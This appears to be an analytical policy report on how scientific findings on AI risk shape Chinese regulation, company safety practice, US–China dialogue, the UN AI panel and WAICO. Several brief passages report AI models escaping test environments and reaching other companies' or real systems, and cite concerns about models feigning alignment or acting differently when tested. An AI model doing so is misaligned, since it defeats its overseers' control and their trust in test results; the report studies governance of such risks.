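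Scholars have written their own draft AI laws. One, led from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposes a dedicated regulator and licences for high-risk AI activities. A 13-page draft from Nanjing University, summarised by Concordia AI, sorts AI mainly by use. It would ban terrorist uses and large-scale unlawful surveillance, and it treats courts, hospitals and critical infrastructure as high-risk. AI Safety in China reported that in late 2025 a senior legal scholar argued that the central government should be able to pause AI systems that pose existential risks. This proposal, which has not been adopted, is closer to Bengio's concerns than the two drafts are.

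The table compares the measures that do exist, or that regulators have at least published.

| Measure | Status | What it checks | Frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules, 2023 | In force | A service, before the company offers it to the public | No; mainly politically sensitive output |
| Ethics review measures, April 2026 | Final | A research project, before it starts | No specific test |
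| Opinions on AI agents, May 2026 | Guidelines | Agents in sensitive sectors, through filing and testing | Names "loss of operational control", but no test of dangerous abilities |
| Revised internet service rules, July 2026 | Draft | Services that can sway public opinion | No |
| Industry ministry benchmark, July 2026 | Being built | Nothing yet | Not among its six dimensions |
| Notice on devices with built-in agents, November 2026 | Issued | Phones and similar devices, before they may use the network | No; permissions, data and users' rights |

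No measure in the table requires developers to find out whether a model can help with weapons or resist human control. Shanghai AI Laboratory has no power over other developers, and the framework it wrote with Concordia AI is voluntary for them. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, gives a different impression by saying that the laboratory "requires" tests for extreme risks before release.

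The opinions on agents come closest. The CAC, the planning agency and the industry ministry issued them on 8 May, asking developers to get better at detecting, blocking and undoing improper behaviour and leaving the final decision with the user. Regulators can impose filing, testing and product recalls in sensitive sectors. Scrutiny depends on where an agent works, so a simple agent in a hospital would face more than a very capable one doing office tasks.

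According to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026), part of the reasoning is that many Chinese experts find American scenarios of runaway agents unrealistic, because people can cap an agent's computing quota, credit and permissions or shut it down. These controls work for an agent that stays within its limits, but two months later OpenAI's models got out of a closed test environment and into another company's systems. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that the opinions are meant to carry out the State Council's "AI plus" plan for spreading AI through the economy. The opinions list loss of control alongside data poisoning and privacy leaks, which suggests that the phrase refers to malfunction more than to the danger Bengio and colleagues describe. The shared findings seem to be absent from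 the opinions.

The ethics review measures have more legal force. The industry ministry and nine other bodies require universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees to review projects before they begin. Some high-risk projects also need a second review by outside experts. The final text dropped a phrase that would have let institutions do this only "where conditions permit". A committee could ask whether a project might produce a dangerous model, but Concordia AI thinks the effect will depend on details that officials have not yet written.

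The industry ministry's benchmark is meant to test compliance. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported in July that a research centre under the ministry was recruiting companies and experts to help build it. It will cover 31 risks and score models on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will include attempts to break through models' safeguards, which overlap with research on misuse. But a model could score well on all six dimensions and still be very good at planning a cyberattack.

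On 1 September the CAC itself used stronger language when Wang Lihong, a deputy head of its cybersecurity bureau, listed five dangers at a press conference and said that the risk of extreme loss of control called for high vigilance. CCTV News' *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) gives as evidence a series of recent incidents in which large technology companies' models escaped test environments and attacked real systems. Wang also warned that AI lowers the barriers to entry in biology and genetics, but presented this as a threat to research ethics and did not mention weapons. Two weeks later, when a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry how China assessed the risk of AI-made biological weapons, its spokesperson pointed to the Framework and the United Nations, according to Yicai.

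Wang's fifth danger, "technological hegemony", included an accusation that certain countries fabricate test reports to smear other countries' models. Wang named no report, but the American and British governments test Chinese models most publicly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published in July, covers a model from the Beijing company Moonshot. The CAC therefore accepts American companies' evidence of loss of control in their own models, but regards at least some foreign results about Chinese models as propaganda. Wang's warning created no new duty.

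Scientists do have one route into future rules, a working group on AI safety that TC260 set up in the spring. Its chair, Zhou Bowen, heads Shanghai AI Laboratory and contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Concordia AI is also a member. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise each other's test results, according to AI Safety in China (2026). Four days later, TC260 published its six priorities for 2026, which include agent safety and safeguards but no test for weapons or loss of control. Standards take time to write, so the group's influence may not show until 2027.

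The CAC could also add such tests to the filing system it already runs. Zhao Jingwu writes in *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* (2026), published in the state newspaper Legal Daily, that the national plan for digital development up to 2030 calls for better filing of generative AI, and for assessment and filing of agents. Companies already have to assess a service before release, so adding a section on cyberattacks or biological weapons would be a modest legal change. But the draft internet rules of July are still far from that step. CCTV News reported that they would require a security assessment based on a service's power to sway opinion or mobilise people.

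### What Chinese companies did

Seventeen Chinese companies made voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, about a month before the Report's first full edition came out. The Report's interim edition could have influenced them, but the Seoul summit in May 2024 is a more likely model, since developers made similar promises there and only one Chinese company signed. Scientists had already warned about the dangers, so their findings probably served as a justification for the commitments.

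SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 Chinese model releases and found a matching published safety result for only 31 (3.6%), nine of them by launch. For 813 it found no safety disclosure at all, according to China Economic Review. The remaining 13 presumably had some disclosure but no result for that specific model. Because the count starts in 2021, many of the models predate the commitments, so the figures are better evidence of overall disclosure habits than of whether the 17 signatories did what they promised.

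Concordia AI's count is more favorable. It found that five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety results with at least one release in the past year, according to a September 2026 column in Jewish World Review. The two counts are compatible because Concordia counts companies and SemiAnalysis counts releases. A company that published results for one of its 20 releases would count as reporting in Concordia's figure but score 5% by SemiAnalysis's method.

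No comparable count seems to exist for American companies, so the size of the gap is hard to judge. American developers also skip some releases. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Many of the 857 Chinese releases are probably small or minor versions that an American company would have treated the same way. For leading models, the American record is clearly stronger. OpenAI published safety findings on GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, including its ability to find unknown security flaws without step-by-step help. Later that month it cancelled the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because internal tests showed it fell short of the company's safety and alignment standards, Xinhua reported.

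No Chinese company is known to have cancelled a leading model for that reason, but two have made smaller sacrifices. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, a competitive model, by two weeks. On Z.ai's own coding benchmark, the model completed 34.5% of tasks, against 29.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public. Bengio and colleagues had made the same point in the Report, but Z.ai acted on its own discovery that the model could find flaws in widely used software.

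Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, and published the weights in November. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of a 57.5-point improvement. That is a real sacrifice, since the same skill helps defenders and programmers, but the model is still far more capable of attacks than its predecessor.

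Of the company decisions, Moonshot's most resembles a scientific recommendation. Three months earlier, the 2026 Singapore Consensus had proposed that rivals share filters for dangerous training data. Nobody from Moonshot is on the contributor list, though its engineers could have read the research on filtering directly. American and British testers examined the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, and in August the model got around the controls of a British test environment, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Moonshot may have got the idea for the method from shared findings, while outside attention to its model gave it a reason to act.

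### Talks between Washington and Beijing

China and the United States had held official talks on AI risk only once before 2026, in Geneva in May 2024. ChinaFile notes that Foreign Ministry officials, not technical experts, led the Chinese side. The science ministry, the CAC and the industry ministry supported them. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the US side. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* concludes that Beijing treated the talks largely as a way to steady relations, while Washington treated them as a way to manage risk.

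A former American official interviewed by ChinaTalk had a similar impression of Beijing's motives. In the official's account, China was at first uninterested, and unhappy about export controls, but changed its mind after realising that other countries were looking to China and the United States for leadership and that talking had little downside. This explanation does not involve scientific evidence.

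After President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, China announced a new intergovernmental dialogue. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said it would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors". Scientists and policy scholars had been discussing that subject for months. Tsinghua's security centre, CISS, discussed it with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, in Munich in February, and then published a report on terrorists and criminals using AI. In April, according to Tsinghua AIR, Bengio, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed the London statement about cyberattacks by such groups.

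The order of events suggests that scientific agreement had some influence, but both governments also had their own reasons to fear criminals with strong AI. In Brookings' *From Geneva AI security and US China dialogue* (2026), David Edelman, who has taken part in unofficial American–Chinese talks on AI for seven years, described "mutual anxiety" about AI's effects on security. Unofficial talks may have shown each government that the other shared its worry.

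An essay on the summit from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks, cites the Report to argue that AI is advancing fast and that managing its risks has become a global issue. It gives Anthropic's Mythos model as an example. According to Concordia AI, the essay concludes that only China and the United States can lead the world towards an effective framework. The essay is clearly using the Report as justification, since the Report makes no such recommendation and the essay's larger subject is how the two powers should coexist.

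Other Chinese scholars gave more practical advice that month. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua suggested joint or parallel exercises, exchanges on how to test models, and a way to communicate about AI incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan also wanted incident reporting, but said China would not accept a framework defined by the United States alone. The advice overlaps with the Singapore Consensus, which lists incident records and risk thresholds as areas of mutual interest.

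In September the governments took up one of these ideas. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security (Chan, 2026, *China and the US are competing for AI dominance*). China's commerce ministry then announced that the first dialogue had taken place. After President Xi's visit to the White House, Xinhua reported eight points of agreement, including a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular AI dialogue, with another round due in November. It is unclear whether that round took place.

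The United States proposed notification two months after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. China had a similar motive. On 13 September its minister of state security wrote that advanced American models such as Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. According to *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, a report by the French news agency AFP in Hürriyet Daily News, the hacking ability of the best models was changing how Beijing saw the dangers. Until then Chinese policymakers had concentrated on problems such as deepfakes and child safety.

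Nobody who worked on the Report or the Singapore Consensus appears to have been publicly named as an adviser to either delegation. The closest links on the Chinese side are Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, and Fu Ying, who urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference in February. Either could have briefed officials privately. Bengio spoke to the UN Security Council the day before the White House summit, but he was addressing all its members.

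Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, sees a similarity between Xi's remark at the White House that AI must stay "always under human control" and that meeting, where Bengio told the Council that AI should remain demonstrably under our control. The similarity is weak evidence that the meeting influenced Xi, because he had used almost the same words in Shanghai in July and the science ministry's ethical norms had included the idea in 2021.

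Trump was less willing to discuss rules in public. On the morning of the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. In November the two leaders met again in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific economic summit. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi again called for human control and cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Scientific evidence seems to have played no visible part in either position.

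The incident channel will need technical staff if it is to do more than pass messages. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) warns that leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies on both sides can evaluate models and define thresholds. The United States has a government testing body, CAISI. China's testers are spread across research institutes, and the CnAISDA network did no testing of its own in mid-2025. The shared definitions and test methods in the Singapore agenda would be useful if the two sides had to agree on whether an event was a malfunction, an attack or a loss of control.

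### The United States and the European Union

Like China, the United States has no general requirement to test for frontier risk. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to design a voluntary framework, built around cybersecurity, under which developers would give the government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release. The order rejects mandatory licensing, though American officials may see a leading model earlier than Chinese officials do.

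The administration had declined to back the Report four months before the order, and had begun by dismissing AI safety altogether, according to the former official who spoke to ChinaTalk. Its position shifted because the models had changed. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that in June intelligence allies were warning that AI would sharply accelerate cyberattacks within months, and officials were still arguing over how Anthropic should release its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that episode a "debacle" and a setback for stable American governance. On 29 September the heads of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia signed further safety commitments at the White House, also voluntary.

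Axios also found that confusion over how to measure AI risk was slowing American preparations. Scientific agreement might have helped with this, but the shared documents contain little that an official could copy into a rule. The Report makes no recommendations, and the Singapore Consensus lists better measurement and agreed thresholds among the problems still to solve, so a regulator in Washington or Beijing who accepted every finding would still have to choose the tests and limits.

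The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, lists four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Developers who follow the code are expected to send a safety report to the EU's AI Office before putting a model on the market.

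The EU adopted the Act in 2024, before the first full edition of the Report, so the Report cannot have caused it, but it could have influenced the code, which came out in July 2025. Bengio was one of the chairs who drafted the code's safety chapter, and no contributor to the shared assessments has had a comparable public role in a Chinese or American rule. His role is good evidence of influence, but it does not show how much of the text came from scientists, because companies and governments also commented on the drafts. Putting the Act into practice has been slow. Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes* (2026) reports that EU negotiators provisionally agreed on 7 May 2026 to simplify parts of it, partly because some of the standards and guidance that companies need were unfinished.

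## Why does China want the United Nations to assess AI risk?

China seems to want the UN to assess AI risk mainly because a UN assessment includes the developing countries whose support China seeks, and because it covers unequal access to AI as much as AI's dangers. A wish to control the findings is a weaker explanation, because governments have less formal say over the UN Scientific Panel's text than over the International AI Safety Report's. Chinese officials do not appear to have compared the panel and the report in public, so their motives have to be inferred from what they say about the UN and what they do there.

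### How the UN panel came about

The UN panel grew out of a recommendation by a high-level body that advised the Secretary-General on AI, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. Zeng Yi, who advises on the Report as the Chinese government's nominee to its panel, was a member of that body, according to *Advisory and Working Groups*, a web page of his research group, BrainCog. He therefore had a part in proposing the UN's assessment.

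Governments then disagreed about how closely to supervise the panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, described the talks in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026). The bloc wanted governments to give the panel some guidance on its administration and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. China usually negotiates alongside the bloc at the UN and may have taken the same position, but its role in these talks is unclear.

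Both sides wanted to keep technology companies from influencing the panel, but four of its members work mainly for American ones (Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce). The two sides also could not agree on detailed operating principles, and the resolution they adopted in August 2025 left the panel's working methods open.

Secretary-General António Guterres chose the 40 names from candidates in 140 countries (Shein, 2026, *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*). When the list reached the General Assembly on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. China, Russia, and American allies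 in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United States also withheld its support from the Report that month, while China stayed in both assessments. Two American scientists nevertheless sit on the UN panel.

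Britain voted for the list and urged the members to agree on and publish rules for using evidence and handling disagreements. China's representative asked the panel to make capacity-building a "core issue". In UN usage, capacity-building means helping poorer countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions they lack.

The panel first met on 3 March. Its members met in person once, for three days, and held more than 60 online meetings before publishing their preliminary report on 1 July.

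### Song Haitao and Wang Jian

The panel's two Chinese members are best known for building technology and companies. One of them, Song Haitao, heads the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, which the city government and Shanghai Jiao Tong University jointly support and which is separate from Shanghai AI Laboratory. Song also co-leads a national working group on standards for humanoid robots, and his team has helped draft more than 100 standards, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Global Top 40! United Nations Announces Membership List* (2026).

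Song's published views are mostly about industry and development. In *Shanghai AI Institute Chief Song Haitao Sets Out China's Plan*, an interview with Zhang (2025), he said his institute had incubated more than 30 companies and that he hoped China could help countries such as Brazil build "sovereign AI" from open-source models. He also called for ethical oversight and for cooperation between China and the United States. A few months earlier, in the Shanghai newspaper article *A Source of Global AI Innovation*, he had written about overcoming "chokehold" technologies, which foreign countries can cut off, and about raising China's influence in international debate.

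Wang Jian founded Alibaba's cloud computing business in 2009 and is a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Since 2023 he has run Zhejiang Lab, which had 2,200 employees when the provincial government appointed him, according to Yicai Global. He sits on China's top political advisory body. At its annual session in March 2026, he said that the race with the United States mattered less than which country's AI contributed more to the world, and that open source put China in a good position to contribute, the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) reports.

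Neither Song nor Wang is known for public warnings about advanced AI. Among the Report's Chinese contributors, by contrast, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Zeng had all signed such warnings, and Kwan Yee Ng works for Concordia AI.

It is less clear that Beijing arranged this, because Guterres chose the members from candidates who answered an open call. Governments may have backed particular candidates, since Ukraine's representative described the Russian member as Russia's nominee, but who proposed Song or Wang does not seem to be public. Few of the other members are specialists in frontier risk either. According to the United Nations' *Panel Members*, one of the two Americans works on AI for scientific discovery and the other on linguistics. The panel's mandate covers the opportunities and impacts of AI as well as its risks, so people who apply AI are a natural choice.

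Both men also have links to the Chinese state's work on AI governance. When the CAC announced an AI committee for the World Internet Conference in November 2024, it named Wang chief expert. The South China Morning Post reported that the committee was meant to promote China's view of how to govern AI. Song's university praised him for "advocating for Chinese perspectives in international AI policy conversations". Wang and Song have promised not to take instructions from any government in their work on the UN panel.

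### The UN report and the International AI Safety Report

The preliminary report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) is much broader than the Report's 2026 edition and gives less space to each danger.

| | UN panel, July 2026 | The Report, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | "Emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities |
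| Who wrote it | 40 members, at most two of any nationality | 33 writers under Bengio |
| Writers working in mainland China | 2 | 1 |
| Governments' part in the text | No formal part | Nominees comment on drafts |
| Outside reviewers | Wider consultation to follow publication | Companies and civil society commented before publication |
| Loss of control | Risk "grows significantly" as AI agents gain autonomy | Early signs only; experts disagree widely on likelihood |
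| Biological and chemical misuse | AI is lowering the expertise needed; the extent of the risk is poorly understood | Companies could not rule out meaningful help to novices |

The UN panel covers bias, privacy and environmental harm, which Bengio's team had dropped from the Report that year. It also discusses crop forecasting, health care in poor countries, and languages that AI handles badly. In one of its examples, a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The General Assembly excluded military AI from the panel's work, and the panel has interpreted this as also excluding military uses of chemistry and biology.

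The UN panel sounds more worried about loss of control than Bengio's team did in February. It finds current oversight inadequate against AI systems that pretend to share their developers' aims, or that behave differently when they recognise a test. It also argues that AI companies' growing use of AI to write their own code makes loss of control more likely, because people may eventually have to control systems that can outsmart them. The panel does not estimate how likely loss of control is, and its passages on the subject do not set out the disagreement among experts that the Report describes.

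Some of the difference comes from timing. The UN panel could use evidence from April 2026, by which time Anthropic's Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The panel's support for its claims about control is uneven. It cites a 2015 paper from MIRI for the statement that reliable ways of keeping control over highly autonomous systems "remain underdeveloped". The statement may well be right, but a paper that old cannot establish the state of research in 2026.

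Members affirm only "broad" agreement with the report and need not endorse every point, so Song's and Wang's names on it are not proof that they hold these views on loss of control. They did allow a document with such warnings to appear under their names, as CAICT's staff did in Singapore.

The two assessments share Bengio's leadership, and the UN panel cites the Report's 2026 edition for several of its main points. These include the "evidence dilemma" over whether to act early or wait, and the view that assurances of safety depend largely on developers' goodwill. Their agreement on these points therefore adds little independent support. The panel also cites Zeng's work on an index of countries' AI governance.

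### How China received the findings

State media reported the findings quickly and without criticism. Xinhua's English story also quoted the panel's other co-chair, Maria Ressa, who warned that humanity would fail to realise AI's promised gains on its present course. The story listed all seven of the panel's fields, including "human rights, information and democracy", but did not describe the panel's findings in that field. On 3 July the World Internet Conference's news pages, which China Daily (2026) hosts, also carried the story.

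The UN assessment is also more accessible to Chinese readers than the Report. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its executive summary in all six official UN languages, including Chinese, though the full text came out only in English and French. The 2026 edition of the Report has no official Chinese translation.

The full text contains material that Beijing is unlikely to welcome. The panel warns that AI has expanded governments' capacity to monitor whole populations. It also cites a study of 37 countries in which language models gave more favourable ratings to countries with tighter media control. Neither passage mentions China. The second finding is missing from the executive summary and so from the Chinese version.

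An official Chinese response to the panel's findings is hard to find, though diplomats may have commented when governments met in Geneva the following week. On 31 July China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, held a briefing on AI governance for representatives of more than 70 countries and international organisations. China Daily (2026) reports his remarks on the Shanghai conference, regulation and the UN's role but does not mention the panel's report. China appears to support having a UN panel more visibly than it engages with the panel's findings.

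### China's reasons

Fu Cong told the briefing that China saw the UN as "the main channel and the main platform" for governing AI. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) notes that the government had published a white paper in June on "more just and equitable" global governance. Chinese diplomats give broadly the same reasons each time: all countries should take part on equal terms, developing countries need a stronger voice, and cooperation should follow the UN Charter.

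Equal participation is a reasonable argument for a UN assessment. Eight of the panel's 40 members are African nationals, although four of them hold professorships in Europe or North America. The limit of two members per nationality also helps China. At least ten of the Report's 33 writers worked at American institutions and one at a Chinese institution. The American advantage is much smaller on the panel, where at least seven members work in the United States and two in China, according to their UN biographies.

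China's share of the authors is only 5%, compared with 3% of the Report's writers, so extra influence for Chinese scientists cannot be a large part of why China wants a UN assessment.

**Developing countries' interests** probably matter more. The UN panel, unlike the Report's 2026 edition, treats the gap in access to AI as a central problem, which is close to what China's representative had asked for in February. Others share this concern. At Fu Cong's briefing, Moses Jeres of Zambia's UN mission said that computing power was the main constraint for most African countries. The speakers were guests of the Chinese mission, but the panel also found that the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15%, and all other countries had 10%.

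China also has a commercial interest in UN assessments of AI. Chinese open-weight models and equipment are an obvious starting point for poorer countries building their own AI, as in Song's plans for Brazil. The UN panel calls open-source AI a "critical pillar" of modern technology and credits Chinese developers, naming Qwen and DeepSeek, with giving it a "powerful impetus". It also warns that open models can be misused. The panel adds that better access to computing would reduce "the coercive power of withdrawing compute support", an argument that officials who object to American chip controls could use.

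**The UN Charter** explains less of China's preference for a UN assessment. China can respect the Charter without putting scientific assessment under UN control, since the AI organisation it founded in July follows the Charter's purposes but operates outside the UN.

Outside observers put more weight on diplomatic motives. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, thinks China is trying to set global norms for AI and is aiming its proposals at Asian and African states, which have long dominated debate in the General Assembly. Supporting the panel fits that strategy and had little downside for China, especially once the United States had voted against it. The vote is poor evidence of a coalition behind China, because most US allies also voted yes.

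China might also want some distance from a Report that Britain staffs and a Canadian chairs, though the evidence is thin. Beijing has kept Zeng on the Report's panel throughout, and Britain also supported the UN panel, which the same Canadian co-chairs.

A wish to control the text also does not fit the UN panel as it now stands. The panel has no stage at which governments' nominees comment on drafts, and its members had "full discretion" over the content. Governments may gain influence later, since the panel's rules were unsettled when it began and it has said it is ready to take on new tasks from member states. If the developing countries' bloc again asks for a larger government role, China's position on that request will be better evidence of its motives than its general praise for the UN.

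China also does not seem to have made a special effort to fund this assessment, though it pays its ordinary share of the UN budget. The panel's secretariat thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for the contributions that made its work possible, but does not list China.

### The World Internet Conference proposal

Some Chinese experts want the UN to do much more than assess. In November 2025, three months after the General Assembly created the panel, the World Internet Conference published the report that Zeng led with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. About 40 experts contributed. They warned that advanced AI could threaten strategic stability "and even human survival", and they objected that only a small group of countries took part in cross-border safety tests of frontier models. AI Safety in China summarises what they proposed instead:

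- Countries would first agree on which uncontrollable risks could threaten human survival. They would jointly restrict the use of AI in sensitive areas related to missiles and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Shared tests and testing platforms would then provide early warning across borders.
- If the warnings pointed to a catastrophic risk, countries would activate an emergency plan, which could include suspending dangerous experiments and stopping the use of a model.

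This is closer to an inspection and emergency system than to a scientific review. The UN panel summarises existing research, does not run a testing programme, and cannot order a government or company to stop anything. The restrictions on missiles and weapons would also be hard to reconcile with the panel's non-military mandate. A different UN body, or an agreement among the countries with the most advanced models, would have to provide that authority. The United States, which called even the panel an overreach, is very unlikely to accept such a system at present.

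The idea has some support in China beyond Zeng's group. Li (2026), in *Candidates for UN's AI panel include two Chinese scientists*, reports that Zhang Linghan, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said before the panel's appointment that it could help activate a coordinated response to a global AI crisis. That role goes well beyond what the General Assembly approved. Li also reports Zhang's more conventional view that the panel would give policymakers an objective evaluation of AI.

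China's leaders have probably not adopted the proposal. The CAC organises the conference, so officials who regulate AI had easy access to the report, and Wang Jian's post as chief expert may link it to the UN panel. But according to Concordia AI, the official accounts of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention AI safety.

### What WAICO would do about scientific assessment

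The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body that China proposed and will host in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reports that the ministry had earlier presented the proposal as a response to the aspirations of the Global South. Caixin Global (2026) saw it as a sign of China's ambition to lead on AI standards and infrastructure.

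According to Magliveras's article-by-article analysis of the WAICO agreement, one of the organisation's purposes is to address AI risks collectively, but none of its listed functions is to review scientific evidence. WAICO is to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, build capacity, coordinate rules and technical standards, and encourage open-source development. Fu Cong similarly said at the UN that WAICO would complement the UN's work through capacity-building, policy dialogue, technical cooperation and applications.

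WAICO's governing council, where every member state has a seat, can set up subsidiary bodies, so it could create a scientific committee later. Such a committee would start out less independent than the UN panel because it would answer to governments, which decide by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. WAICO may also accept money from companies and individuals if the council approves and the money does not distort its aims.

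The organisation could still affect how governments use the UN panel's findings. Its functions include promoting "convergence" with the UN's work on AI, and Magliveras cites a suggestion that China will use the organisation to influence UN discussions. Members could agree on a common position in Shanghai and take it to the UN's annual dialogue on AI governance, where the panel presents its report. The 29 signatories make up 15% of the UN's membership, so they would need many other countries to agree with them.

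Magliveras goes further and imagines the UN panel drafting a legal instrument on AI, with WAICO's work as one of its main foundations. That is unlikely under the present mandate, which bars the panel from prescribing policy. WAICO's start is also uncertain. Its agreement takes effect once three countries ratify it, and Magliveras warns that the organisation's future will be in doubt if few others follow.

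## What does China's part in approving climate reports suggest for AI?

Governments can remove sentences from the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. China has used this power mostly against passages that compare countries or concern who should cut emissions, usually alongside other large developing countries. Governments have no such power over the International AI Safety Report or the UN Scientific Panel on AI. If they had to approve an AI assessment in the same way, China would probably accept most general warnings and contest comparisons between countries. AI changes faster than the climate, and companies hold much of the evidence, so the procedure would do more damage to an AI report than to a climate report.

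### How governments approve a climate report

The IPCC has 195 member governments and does no research of its own. Volunteer scientists assess published work in three working groups, which cover climate science, the effects of climate change, and mitigation (ways to cut emissions). Governments agree on the outline of each report and elect the scientists who lead the groups. Experts review the first draft, experts and governments review the second, and governments review the final draft, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014), a record of the panel's Berlin meeting.

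Governments then approve a short summary for policymakers line by line. Most people read only this summary, according to Aberystwyth University's *Inside the political struggle at the IPCC* (2024), by a researcher who has studied the panel for 15 years. Delegates work by consensus, so a few determined governments can hold up a sentence. According to Raman's *Contentious issues at the Berlin climate change meeting*, the report's authors explain their evidence at the meeting and must also agree to the final wording. They can therefore refuse a change that contradicts the evidence, but they cannot make governments keep a sentence. Governments accept the long chapters behind the summary as a whole, without negotiating them.

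### The Berlin session of 2014

The best-documented case involving China is the Berlin session on mitigation, where delegates from 107 countries spent six days on a 33-page text. The draft sorted countries into the World Bank's four income groups to show where emissions were growing. About 15 developing countries objected, including China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and the Philippines, according to Raman, who writes for the Third World Network, an organisation sympathetic to developing countries.

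Part of the objection was scientific. Each country stayed in one income group for the whole period from 1970 to 2010, although some had grown much richer in that time. Suppose a country emitted 1 unit a year for 30 years while it was poor, then 5 units a year for ten years once it was richer. This method would count all 80 units towards the richer group, though the country had emitted 30 of them while poor.

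The objectors also had a political reason. Governments were about to negotiate what became the Paris Agreement, and developing countries expected rich countries to use the groups to demand more from some developing countries. Raman reports that some rich countries' delegates called the data the "weapon" they needed.

The authors replied that income was the most important of the influences on emissions they had assessed, and that dividing the world into developed and developing countries would hide how little the poorest emit. Sweden proposed a footnote, the Netherlands proposed new wording, and the authors offered to remove the word "income" from everything but a footnote. Delegates still did not reach consensus, so they deleted four figures and the related text. One of the deleted figures used regions rather than income groups.

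China made several other requests in Berlin, some of them alone.

| What China asked for or questioned | Who took the same side | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove data by income group | India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and about ten others | Deleted |
| Remove references to the chapters containing those data | India, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Egypt and others | Deleted |
| Questioned whether emissions rose faster in 2000–2010 than in each of the previous three decades | Canada | New wording: "larger absolute decadal increases toward the end of this period" |
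| Questioned high confidence that more than half of all carbon dioxide emissions since 1750 came in the last 40 years | No other government named | "More than half" became "about half", and the totals came out |
| Remove a sentence saying that higher temperatures "cannot be excluded" | No other government named | Deleted |
| Keep a statement that the report recommends no particular goals | Saudi Arabia | New wording: the report assesses options but recommends none |
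| Call the UN climate convention the "primary forum" | Maldives, Brazil, the Philippines, Venezuela | After an American objection, "main multilateral forum" |

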